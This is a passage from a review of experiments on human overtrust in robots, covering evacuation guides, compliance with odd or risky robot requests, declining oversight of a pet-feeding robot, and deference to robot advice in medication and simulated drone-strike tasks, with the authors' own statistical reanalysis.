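However, people follow physical evacuation robots at very high rates. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of experiments in which a smoke alarm went off without warning. About 95% of the 112 participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The highest rate in the online evacuation was 75%. The physical setting probably does make people more willing to follow, but the reason could be the alarm or the experimenters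 nearby rather than the robot's body.

Robinette and colleagues put more weight on the difference between operating a robot and following one. An operator can take over from the robot and also has their own driving to judge by, while an evacuee can't correct the robot and has to choose between its directions and their own intuition. Desai and colleagues found that operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. But this difference can't explain what happened in the hallway on its own, because the people in the survival maze were also following a robot, and nearly half of them stopped following it after one failure.

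It seems to matter more whether the robot had already failed at the same task. In the mazes, it failed to find an exit efficiently, or at all, and then offered to find another one. In the online evacuation, its earlier mistakes were on the way to a meeting room, and they lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 points. The gap in the survival maze was 45 points. A 15-point drop could have gone unnoticed among the 13 people tested in the smoke. When the robot in that experiment failed at the evacuation itself, by pointing to a dark room, only two of six people obeyed it.

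This fits Lee and See's idea that trust can be specific to a function, but the evidence for it is indirect. A proper test would have one group see the robot fail to find an exit and another see it fail to find a meeting room, then put both groups through the same emergency.

People probably stop following a robot after it fails mainly when they can see an alternative. Participants in the mazes had to choose whether to use a robot, and had just read how people typically did without one. Nobody offered the volunteers in the smoke that choice, and few of them noticed the exit sign. The crowd in the online evacuation comes closest to a direct test. The robot's earlier mistakes cut the number of followers by a fifth when there was no crowd, but by about three quarters when a crowd was running the other way.

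The same pattern did not appear when robots stood still and pointed the way. Without a crowd, mistakes lowered the share of people who followed the robot from 27% to 19%, and with a crowd the share was 2% without mistakes and 3% with them. So few people followed a pointing robot against the crowd that mistakes could hardly have lowered the number.

People may also join a crowd for company or because they think its members know where the danger is, not just because it offers another route. It would be more informative to remind only half of the volunteers in a real hallway, before the alarm, that they can leave by any door. Holbrook and colleagues give everyone that reminder, so their study cannot measure its effect.

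## Carrying out odd requests from a robot

People who follow a guide robot often cannot tell whether it is leading them the wrong way, but a mistake is much easier to spot when a robot asks for something absurd. In a 2015 experiment at the University of Hertfordshire, a household robot asked 40 people to pour orange juice into a plant, and 27 of them did. A year later, students at Harvard helped a robot through a locked dormitory door even though some thought the robot might be a bomb.

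### Orange juice for a plant

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a robot's errors make people less willing to do what it asks. Participants came one at a time to a house that a university uses for robot research, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a robot assistant received them. For some participants the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected, while for others it got a selection wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

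The robot then made four requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and then gave them the password to the friend's account.

Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 out of 40 complied with the orange juice request. Salem and colleagues write that people's compliance with the laptop requests would have led to breaches of privacy, but Booth and colleagues, summarising the experiment two years later, write that nobody did anything that breached digital privacy. Salem and colleagues ran the experiment, so their account is probably more reliable.

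"About as likely" could still include a moderate difference. If each condition had 20 people, and 16 poured the juice in one condition and 11 in the other, the gap of 25 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The faults may have reduced compliance somewhat, but they clearly did not make it collapse.

Later experiments have not clearly reproduced this split between ratings and behaviour. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) had people build a toy race car with a factory robot that sometimes missed a part or gave wrong instructions. The faults did not significantly change even how competent people thought the robot was. In *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, Flook, Shrinah and colleagues ran a similar assembly task with 100 people. Those who saw an error gave the robot lower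 trust scores but were no less willing to work with it again. That resembles the Hertfordshire result, but the drop in trust was the only significant finding among 15 tests, and chance alone would produce nearly one on average.

Errors can also change behaviour. According to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, mistakes in Ayaz and colleagues' experiment reduced people's reliance on the robot as well as their trust. Those participants were making decisions with the robot, so its competence mattered to whether they should listen to it. A visitor asked to pour juice into a plant can do so whether or not the robot is competent.

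### Requests that people cannot undo

People's willingness to comply depended more on the type of request than on the robot's performance. Salem and colleagues distinguish revocable requests, whose effects a person can reverse (such as putting letters in the bin), from irrevocable ones (such as pouring juice into soil). People were significantly more reluctant to carry out irrevocable requests, where catching an error matters most. Even so, only 13 of the 40 participants refused to pour the juice.

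In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a small replication, Carnegie Mellon University students Kannan, Yu and colleagues had a robot point to where people should put kitchen items. People again complied about as often with a faulty robot as with a correct one. They hesitated to put a full bottle of dish soap in the trash, which Kannan and colleagues attribute to the action seeming irrevocable. But anyone can take a bottle out of a bin, so people may have been reacting as much to the waste or the oddness of the request as to whether they could undo it.

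In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues sorted the Hertfordshire participants' explanations of what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 described following orders or instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision, followed instructions". Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave that way, and six expressed regret.

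The robot's presence in the room may have contributed. In a 2011 experiment, people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it either way, but those in the room with it were more likely to obey its unusual request to throw books away. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen.

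### Waiting at an emergency exit

Washburn and colleagues looked for a request that people would turn down. They recruited undergraduates in a university library to follow a delivery robot, supposedly to test its navigation. The students were to drop off a package at each of three stops. The last stop was a set of double doors with a sign warning that they were an emergency exit and that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened them, even when the robot waited there for a minute.

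This is weaker evidence of refusal than it seems, because the robot only beeped. Participants were unsure what the beeps meant, and some waited for a signal to open the doors. In a separate test at another door, people did not understand that the robot needed to go through until it asked them aloud to open it. The library experiment shows that people won't set off an alarm when they have to guess what a robot needs, but not what they would do if it asked them directly, as the Hertfordshire robot did.

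Three other students saw the robot nudge the emergency doors. All three thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. Bumping into a door is an obvious fault, but a strange request in a clear voice could have a reason behind it.

People were also cautious at the second stop, outside a common room that looked private. When the packages had no labels, 2 of 11 students who were alone took one inside, and the others left it on the hallway floor. When the packages were labelled with the recipient's name, 5 of 7 went in. The label gave students a reason to be in the room, but it may not be the only cause, because the labelled trials took place later and the robot also spoke in some of them.

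On a different route, the robot stopped beside another emergency exit, and the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed it. Six of the 14 individuals and groups that followed a beeping robot had, compared with none of the six that followed a talking robot. With so few people the difference could be chance, but it fits the suspicion that an engaging robot distracts people from everything else, including exits.

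### A robot at a dormitory door

Booth and colleagues asked people for consent only after testing them. On evenings in March 2016, they stationed a small wheeled robot at the card-controlled entrances of two Harvard dormitories. The robot asked people who approached to let it in and added "Please!" if they ignored it. An operator hidden nearby controlled what it did and said.

The residents had good reason to refuse. Signs at the doors told them not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier an email had warned students about thieves who entered buildings that way. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. In others, it waited inside and asked to be let out.

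| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most of the students who refused the robot's request may have been indifferent rather than protective of the building. Only 3 of 16 students on their own let the robot in. If the others had been protecting the building, students should have been much more willing to let the robot out, but 6 of 10 did not. The difference between the two conditions was not significant, though with 26 people only a very large difference would have been. Many students explained that they did not know what the robot was for and saw no harm in leaving it alone.

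Giving the robot a delivery job made its purpose clear. Almost everyone who met the Robot Grub version believed it was delivering cookies, and nobody cited an unclear purpose as a reason for helping or not helping. The cookies explained why the robot was asking to come in, but they did not show that it was allowed to. According to Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust*, only one of the 108 participants asked whether it had card access. The robot just repeated its request, and that person's group let it in.

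In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) found the same effect at a workplace in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured area. A Pepper robot got in during 8 of 20 encounters. Four staff members challenged it and refused, and people ignored it in the other eight. In about a dozen encounters around lunchtime, it posed as a pizza courier and got in every time. The pizza also kept its hands full, which gave people an ordinary reason to hold the door.

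Neither experiment had a person make the same request. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports then and dormitories in 2016 are hardly comparable, but the figure is a reason not to conclude that people are unusually trusting of robots, since they may be careless about doors in general.

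### Helping a possible bomb

In 15 of the 72 dormitory trials, people identified the robot as a bomb threat, either while talking to it or in the interview afterwards. Seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues add that the participants did not appear to think this was a joke.

People who did not mention a bomb helped less often (16 of 39 individuals and 13 of 18 groups), but the difference was not significant and probably does not mean that fear makes people helpful. Booth and colleagues report asking people who had helped about their concerns, and people who had refused why. Asking about concerns may well bring out more worries than asking for a reason. Some of those who had helped may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked. In another 18 trials, people declined the interview.

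So 13 out of 15 is a poor estimate of how often people who suspect a robot is carrying a bomb will let it in. But at least some of these people recognised a serious danger and helped the robot anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that they assumed someone else would deal with it, since the dormitories had guards and resident staff. One student did run to the security guard, who knew about the study and let them both in.

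### Other reasons for going along

Participants in the Hertfordshire house may have complied because they felt safe in a university study. Eight of them mentioned the experiment or said they would normally have acted differently. Salem and colleagues suspect that more complied for this reason, because they never asked participants about it directly. A few participants mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. In the Carnegie Mellon replication, people with a faultier robot often looked to the experimenters for confirmation before doing something risky. They may have trusted the experimenters to stop anything really harmful.

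Washburn and colleagues add that volunteering for a robot study may itself make people more compliant, because they have already agreed to a small request. They cite an older experiment in which housewives who had answered a short telephone survey were about twice as likely to agree, a few days later, to let a team of men into their homes to classify household products.

The dormitory study largely rules out both explanations, since the students did not know they were in a study and had not agreed to anything. But they could still have guessed that the robot was harmless. A robot outside a Harvard dormitory is quite likely to be a student project, as this one was. In eight trials, people suggested that it might be a prank, though they helped in only three of those. People in Wolfert and colleagues' study could also have guessed that the robot was harmless, because the building housed a technology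 incubator and a microelectronics institute, where a stray robot might well belong to a colleague.

People may comply out of politeness in someone else's home, and the Hertfordshire experiment could not separate that motive from trust. People can find it awkward to refuse a robot. In an experiment described by Robohub, many participants hesitated to say no to a humanoid assistant after it dropped an egg and displayed regret, and one lied to it. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) argue that people judge an expressive robot's mistakes more like social violations than technical faults, so refusing such a robot may feel like a social act too. At the dormitory, however, 13 of 16 people who were alone did not help a robot that asked to come in. If politeness mattered there, people still seem to have needed a recognisable reason for the request.

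Curiosity is a weak explanation for a similar reason. It may account for some of the groups, which often laughed about how novel the robot was, and one student admitted that she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. But the plain robot was also new to individuals, and they seldom helped it. People would have to be much more curious about a robot with cookies to explain the jump from 3 of 16 to 16 of 21. Curiosity is harder to dismiss in the Hertfordshire house, where some participants said they were so absorbed by the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked.

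Low stakes are a more serious problem for the Hertfordshire result. The letters, the plant and the laptop all belonged to a friend who did not really live there. A reviewer of the paper raised this problem, and Salem and colleagues reply that an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a truly risky version. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of robots making requests and asked whether they would comply, and why. When a robot asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable, 66% or 88% said they would, depending on which of two robots asked. When it asked for their own ID, only 25% or 38% did. These answers are only predictions about an imagined encounter, but they suggest that people are more careful when they would bear the loss themselves.

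A bomb in their own dormitory would do students serious harm, but a student who thought of one could still have put the chance at one in a million. Holding the door might then not have been such a bad misjudgment. Booth and colleagues did not ask how likely people thought a bomb was. Students who reported more trust in autonomous systems were somewhat more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), though they may have inferred that trust from having helped.

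The dormitory robot also had not malfunctioned. It made the request its operator intended and drove through the door when someone held it open, so the study can't show whether people would help a robot they had just seen fail. Salem and colleagues tested this, but with people who knew they were in an experiment and had little to lose personally. None of these experiments had a visibly faulty robot make a risky request of people who did not know they were being studied. Salem and colleagues think observing people who don't know they are in an experiment could be very informative, but that researchers would not get ethical approval for it.

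## Checking a robot less as it keeps working well

A household robot may work perfectly for weeks before it fails, and by then its owner may have stopped checking it. Ullrich and colleagues simulated this with a pet-feeding robot and an imaginary cat. The robot made no mistakes for three weeks, and people checked on it less and less often. When it broke down in the fourth week, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died.

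### Four weeks with a pet feeder

The participants, mostly students, imagined going on a 28-day safari and leaving a beloved cat at home with the robot. Each day they chose between a day safari, which showed them jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a dull car trip to another village. On the car trip, they found out whether the robot had fed the cat and could call relatives for help if it had not. They knew the cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot's failure lasted three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner spent those days on safari.

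| Time | Average trust (0 to 10) | Average checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, with the failure | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Even in the first week, people checked on fewer than half of the days. If someone makes c checks a week and picks the days at random, the chance of missing all three days of the failure is

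(1 − c/7)³

This comes to 16% at the first week's rate and 30% at the third week's. The decline in checking would nearly double the risk to the cat, but both figures are well below the 58.2% of cats that died. The most likely explanation is that some people checked on most days and many hardly checked at all. The timing of checks also matters, because someone who checks every third day makes about 2.3 checks a week, the same as the average in week three, but never misses three days in a row.

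The reason for the decline is also uncertain. People may have checked less because they trusted the robot more, or because they were tired of watching a car trip. Every participant's robot had a perfect record, so there was no comparison group whose robot sometimes failed.

In a preliminary survey, 186 people ranked their own experience as the most important reason to trust a robot, ahead of its reputation and demonstrations of its abilities. The main experiment tested all three. Before the trip, participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully or badly, and read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. At first, average trust was 3.5 among people who had seen the robot fail and 6.5 among those who had seen it succeed. A week later, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6.

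Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked, though the effect of the reviews narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the people who had watched the robot fail, 52% lost their cat, compared with 64% of those who had watched it succeed. The figures were 55% after bad reviews and 61% after good ones. These differences could be chance, but the study was too small to show that warnings are useless. With about 55 people in each condition, the result for the video is compatible with anything from a 30-point reduction in deaths to a 6-point increase. Still, more than half of the people who were warned lost their cat, so the warnings were a poor safeguard.

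### What eight good checks can show

Participants saw the feeding results only on days when they made the car trip. The average person made 8.1 trips in the first three weeks, and so had seen about eight successful feedings and no failures. Suppose that the robot fails each day with probability f, whatever happened the day before. The highest plausible f is the one that gives eight successes in a row a chance of only 5%:

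(1 − f)⁸ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.31

From their checks, the average person could not rule out that the robot failed on up to 31% of days. Someone who checked every day would have seen 21 successes and could have ruled out failure rates above about 13%.

Lasting faults are easier to rule out. If a feeder stays jammed until somebody fixes it, a successful feeding on Friday means it was not jammed on Wednesday or Thursday either. Eight checks spread over three weeks are then nearly as informative as 21. But a feeder with a 13% chance of jamming each day would still jam about once every eight days, leaving the cat unfed.

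People had other reasons to think the robot was better than this, such as knowing that most products on sale work. The calculation only shows how little they could learn from their own checks. Their trust still rose from 7.2 to 7.8 between the end of the first week and the end of the third, while the average person saw about five more feedings.

Checking a robot less also makes it harder to discover that one is checking too little. An owner who trusts the robot too little checks often, sees it succeed and can relax, but an owner who trusts it too much seldom looks and may learn about a fault only after it has done damage. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, note that operators accept advice more readily, and hand over more of their mental work, when they judge automation to be more reliable. Operators who overestimate its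 reliability therefore have fewer chances to correct their judgement.

### Whether checking less was reasonable

Ullrich and colleagues concede that their design could seem "unfair", since anyone would trust a machine with such a good record. This objection is serious because checking takes effort, and a good record is a reason to check less often.

Suppose someone would give up 100 outings to save the cat, and is considering giving up one outing every third day to check on the robot. If long failures start on one day in 100, there is about a 3% chance that one has started since the last check, so each check is worth about three outings. If long failures start on only one day in 1,000, each check is worth 0.3 of an outing, and the person should skip it and go on the outing. Three perfect weeks do little to show which failure rate is right, because they would happen 81% of the time at the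 higher rate and 98% of the time at the lower one. The right choice therefore depends mostly on what the person had reason to believe about the robot before the trip.

The study's best evidence of overtrust therefore comes from the people who had watched the robot fail on video. They had seen one failure and then about eight successes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 43%. Yet they did not check the robot significantly more often than people who had watched it succeed. Asking them how often they expected the robot to fail would have been more informative.

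The imagined stakes are a bigger weakness. No real cat was in danger, and participants found the jungle videos more enjoyable than the car trip, which was boring. A person who expected the robot to fail could therefore still have chosen the safari for entertainment. Pet owners lost slightly fewer cats than other participants (51% against 63%), though this difference too could be due to chance. Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but many had let the imaginary cat die, and they may have been wrong about what they would do for a real one.

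The reward for not checking is less of a flaw, because people outside the laboratory also have better things to do than check a robot that seems to be working, and they often use a robot to save that time. But the reward means that the number of checks depends on how much people wanted to go on safari as well as how much they trusted the robot.

### Mistakes while feeding and bathing people

Owners of the imaginary cat could avoid seeing the robot's mistakes, but this is harder for people being fed by a robot. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied ten younger adults at a university (average age 26) and nine older adults at an independent living facility (average age 82). A robot arm scooped up food and brought it to within a few centimetres of their mouths. The younger adults also lay in a hospital bed while a different robot wiped shaving cream off their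 lower leg with a wet cloth.

Each task had nine trials, in three sets of three. The robot worked properly in the first set. Over the other two, each person experienced three deliberate errors, ranging from an empty spoon or an unfinished wipe to food flung at the person or the robot's arm pressing down on their leg. After each set, participants rated the robot's reliability and competence, how well they understood it, and their faith in it.

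In the bathing task, all the ratings except faith fell after the first errors but returned almost to their original level after the third set, even though the errors continued. In the feeding task, the younger adults' ratings fell and stayed down. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less severe. Some people also had two errors in the second set and only one in the third, so they had fewer to react to at the end. If slightly more of the ten people had the errors in that order than in the reverse, that could explain part of the recovery.

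Despite the higher ratings, only three of nine younger adults said they might buy the bathing robot for an older relative, and four said it was not competent enough to replace a human caregiver.

The older adults' ratings of the feeding robot did not change significantly after the errors. When the researchers asked whether it had performed as expected, four of the nine older adults mentioned errors, compared with eight of the nine younger ones. This is only weak evidence that older people overlook a robot's mistakes. The change in ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Half of the younger adults had worked with robots before, while none of the older ones had, so experience could matter more than age. An older person may also have noticed a spilled spoonful but thought it too unimportant to mention. When the older adults discussed whether they would use or buy the robot,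 83% of their statements concerned something other than its performance, such as the loss of human contact.

Participants could only watch, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have checked the robot less or stepped in later. They may also have rated the robot highly while being realistic about its faults. Wald and colleagues cite research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which people with motor impairments would accept errors from a feeding robot up to 30% of the time.

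### What parents expect of an exoskeleton

*Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2018) surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about exoskeletons, which are powered frames that people wear to help them move. At the time, these devices could help only with slow walking in controlled conditions. When asked what their child would try to do in one, 83 parents chose walking, but 59 also chose running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. About 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton.

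Borenstein and colleagues take this as a sign of possible overtrust, but they acknowledge the question was about trust in the child rather than the device. A parent who expects a child to try running may not think the exoskeleton makes running safe, and may plan to watch closely. One parent feared the device would give her daughter "false confidence" and that her daughter would fall while running or climbing.

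Forty-six percent of the parents wanted a call or text message if their child got into a risky situation. A parent who waits for a message instead of watching depends on the exoskeleton to recognise the danger. Another 14% wanted the exoskeleton to stop working in a risky situation, which, as Borenstein and colleagues point out, could seriously hurt a child who was climbing.

The sample was unusual. About three quarters of the parents were men, two thirds had an advanced degree, and three quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton. All the answers came through Facebook within two days, and the researchers could not fully prevent people from answering twice. A single survey also cannot show whether parents watch their children less as they get used to the device.

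### Repeated use over weeks and months

Research on cars gives a better idea of how monitoring changes with experience. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 22 people made five 25-minute drives in a simulator. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. People trusted the system more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They looked away for about 20% of each drive, with no significant change across drives, but their individual glances away tended to get longer. A monitoring system warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds, which probably limited any decline in attention.

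Near the end of the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without braking or giving a warning. Two people hit the barrier, and several others came within 1.5 seconds of doing so. Since nobody faced this failure on their first drive, the experiment can't show whether experience had made their reactions worse.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that harmless failures at regular intervals, such as a coffee machine pouring too much water about every third time, might stop people from trusting a machine too much. They admit that such failures would cause needless trouble and damage the maker's reputation. Nkusi and colleagues tested a milder approach in a second experiment, in which the car asked 23 other drivers to take over five times in each drive because it had reached its limits. These drivers trusted the system less than the first group, but they had already trusted it less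 before the first drive, so the requests cannot fully explain the difference. They also spent about as much time looking away as the first group.

Nkusi and colleagues cite earlier trials on real roads in which drivers became distracted and took their hands off the wheel more often over four weeks. Those drivers could have been hurt, so imagined stakes cannot explain why they paid less attention. But the trials used systems from 2017, and newer cars monitor their drivers differently.

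Experience can also make people more selective about what they leave to a robot. In Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues' *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), six blind people used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three sessions over three weeks. When people blocked the way, a participant could either speak to them or press a button to have the robot ask them to move. Participants increasingly left the asking to the robot in noisy or crowded places, but kept doing it themselves in quieter ones. This looks more like the functionally specific trust that Lee and See recommend than a general loss of vigilance. But participants were choosing who should speak to bystanders, and the study did not test whether they became better or worse at catching the robot's errors.

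As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded how often people check a helping robot in their own homes over several months. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of trust in robots that assist older adults. Most took place in laboratories and relied on what people said in questionnaires, interviews and surveys. In one long home study, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, lived with a small talking robot for 18 months. They found it easy to use, and four of them wanted to keep using it. The researchers assessed the robot's usability and the women's psychological state, so the study doesn't show whether the women became less likely to question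 what it told them.

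## Giving up one's own judgement when a robot disagrees

In several experiments, people who already had an answer dropped it and sided with a robot that gave a different one, often when they had been right. The robot's mistakes should be much easier to catch in this situation than those a pet-feeding robot makes while its owner is away, because the disagreement shows that somebody is wrong.

### Medication at four or at five

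Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a first-person video of a user arriving home from mindfulness training. The user asks the family's health robot, a talking head with an animated face, to record the session. The robot does so, then says it is 4 PM and time for some medication. The user remembers the time as 5 PM and questions this. Participants then had to decide what to do as if they were the user.

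Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. Another nine answered "Other", and one would not take the medication. When asked for the most likely reason for the conflict, 63 people blamed the user, usually for misremembering, and 35 blamed the robot.

| Most likely reason for the conflict | People | Took the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
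| Something about the robot, such as a malfunction | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The 16 people who blamed the robot and still chose the time it gave may not all have overtrusted it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to go along with a machine than to think the problem through, but their category of robot-related reasons includes updated settings, and an update may be correct. Participants also chose a time before they explained the conflict, so someone who had just picked 4 PM had a reason to blame the user's memory.

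Half of the participants saw a robot that only stated the time. The other half saw one that gave a fuller explanation, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account. The fuller explanation greatly changed whom people blamed. Of the people who saw it, 19 of 88 blamed the user, compared with 44 of 88 in the other group. It also more or less suggested that someone else could have changed the information, and 31 people thought so, compared with 4 in the other group. About the same number in each group blamed the robot (18 and 17).

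The fuller explanation did not measurably change the decision. Among those who chose one of the two times, 61 of 83 took the robot's after the brief explanation and 52 of 83 after the full one. The difference could be chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a 25-point drop to a 3-point rise in the percentage who took the robot's time. A drop would make sense, because people who blamed the user nearly always took the robot's time, while most who suspected another person did not. If people with each belief had followed the robot at the same rates in both groups, the shift in blame would have reduced the number who followed it by about 13, and the actual reduction was nine. The study was probably too small to show whether explanations work as a remedy.

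A friendlier robot, which greeted the user and recalled earlier conversations, persuaded 62 of 84 people, compared with 51 of 82 for a curt one, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The study's main weakness is that participants weighed a fictional user's memory, not their own, against a device's record. They may have found that memory easier to dismiss than one of their own. Wang and colleagues also never reveal the correct time, so we can't tell how many participants were wrong. Siding with the robot's schedule is not foolish in itself, since home health robots exist partly because people forget their medication.

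### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, every question had a right answer. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, and each photograph had a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its own opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They did this 12 times, without ever learning whether they or the robot had been right.

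The robot told participants that it could process this kind of image but was fallible, and that the final decision was theirs. It could not actually process the images, and it disagreed with each participant in half of the rounds, regardless of the correct answer.

In Experiment 1, 135 university students kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed with them, but reversed it 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were correct 72.1% of the time. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

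These figures make it possible to estimate how well people chose when to give in. Let c be the share of correct first answers that they abandoned, and w the share of wrong ones. Assume that first answers were also 72.1% correct in the rounds where the robot went on to disagree. With only two possible answers, abandoning a wrong one always produces the right one. The reversals and the final correct answers then give two equations:

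0.721c + 0.279w = 0.583

0.721(1 − c) + 0.279w = 0.538

The solution is c ≈ 0.53 and w ≈ 0.72. In 100 disagreements, people would start with 72 right answers and abandon 38 of them, and start with 28 wrong answers and correct 20. They would have done better to ignore the robot. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 2.6 to 1, so listening to the robot could improve their accuracy only if they abandoned wrong answers more than 2.6 times as readily as right ones, and they did so only about 1.35 times as readily.

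The robot was wrong in 72 of the 100 disagreements, and people kept their own answer in 34 of those, a rough catch rate of about 47%. That is low, given that they had the right answer before the robot disagreed.

The percentages are approximate because they depend on the assumption about first answers. Holbrook and colleagues confirm the direction with a regression, in which people were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. They found this again in their second experiment, but the calculation behind these percentages gives the opposite result when applied to that experiment's overall figures, so the assumption probably fails there.

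People were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies". The researchers, who had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike, infer that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If so, bad advice to attack may be somewhat easier to resist than bad advice to hold back. But when the robot disagreed, participants still went against their first identification in 61.9% of their decisions about the missile.

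### Confidence and apparent intelligence

People who kept their own answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident in it (66 on a scale from 0 to 100) than people who switched to the robot's (49). So people relied on the robot most when they were unsure, which is sensible. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards (48). They seem to have accepted the robot's answer as the better choice without really believing it.

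The robot's agreement raised people's confidence more than its disagreement lowered it. People became 16 points more confident on average when the robot agreed with them, while those who kept their answer when it disagreed became about 9 points less confident. Since the robot agreed at random, its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right, and some people became more confident in a wrong one. This effect is easy to overlook because nobody changes their mind, but a person who has made the same mistake as a robot will be harder to correct afterwards.

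People who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. In experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only out of deference to authority. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the task, without having seen any results that could have corrected their impressions. They may have judged the robot's intelligence partly from how often they had followed it, much as people in the smoke experiment inferred that they trusted the guide from having followed it.

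### Whether the robot's body matters

In experiment 1, 66 people sat near a life-size humanoid and 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height. Those with the physical robot rated it as slightly more intelligent but were no more likely to give in to it. By contrast, Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more likely to throw books away when the robot asking them was in the room.

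The type of influence may explain the difference. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* summarises research in which machines reliably influenced people as sources of information, but exerted social pressure only inconsistently, often when they had humanlike features. A robot's physical presence could matter a great deal when it makes an odd request, because refusing someone face to face is awkward. In the drone task, people had to judge whether they or the robot had remembered the symbol correctly, and a robot can be right about that without being in the room. Holbrook and colleagues offer another explanation, that both versions were so humanlike that a physical body added little.

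Experiment 2 tested the effect of human likeness with 423 people online. One group had the animated humanoid, and another had a box-like machine with cameras that spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third group had the same machine, but after explaining the task it gave its opinions only as text. When the robot disagreed, people reversed 67.9% of their answers with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text version. Adding a humanlike face and body to a conversational voice did not make people reverse more answers, and the voice raised the rate by only three or four points. Across the three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed, which is worse than guessing.

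Other results on appearance are mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an experiment in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike. It also cites several experiments that found no significant effect. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, whether a counsellor looked humanlike or machinelike had no significant overall effect on trust.

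The task may account for some of this variation. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, people are less likely to choose nonhuman advisers for social tasks than for analytical ones. Remembering a symbol is an analytical task, and an adviser doesn't need a humanlike face to do it. A machinelike robot might have been less persuasive if people had been judging whether a stranger was lying. Appearance also seems to matter more in Holbrook's virtual emergencies, where people followed humanoids more often, but choosing whom to follow in an emergency involves more than comparing two answers.

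### When people can check the answer

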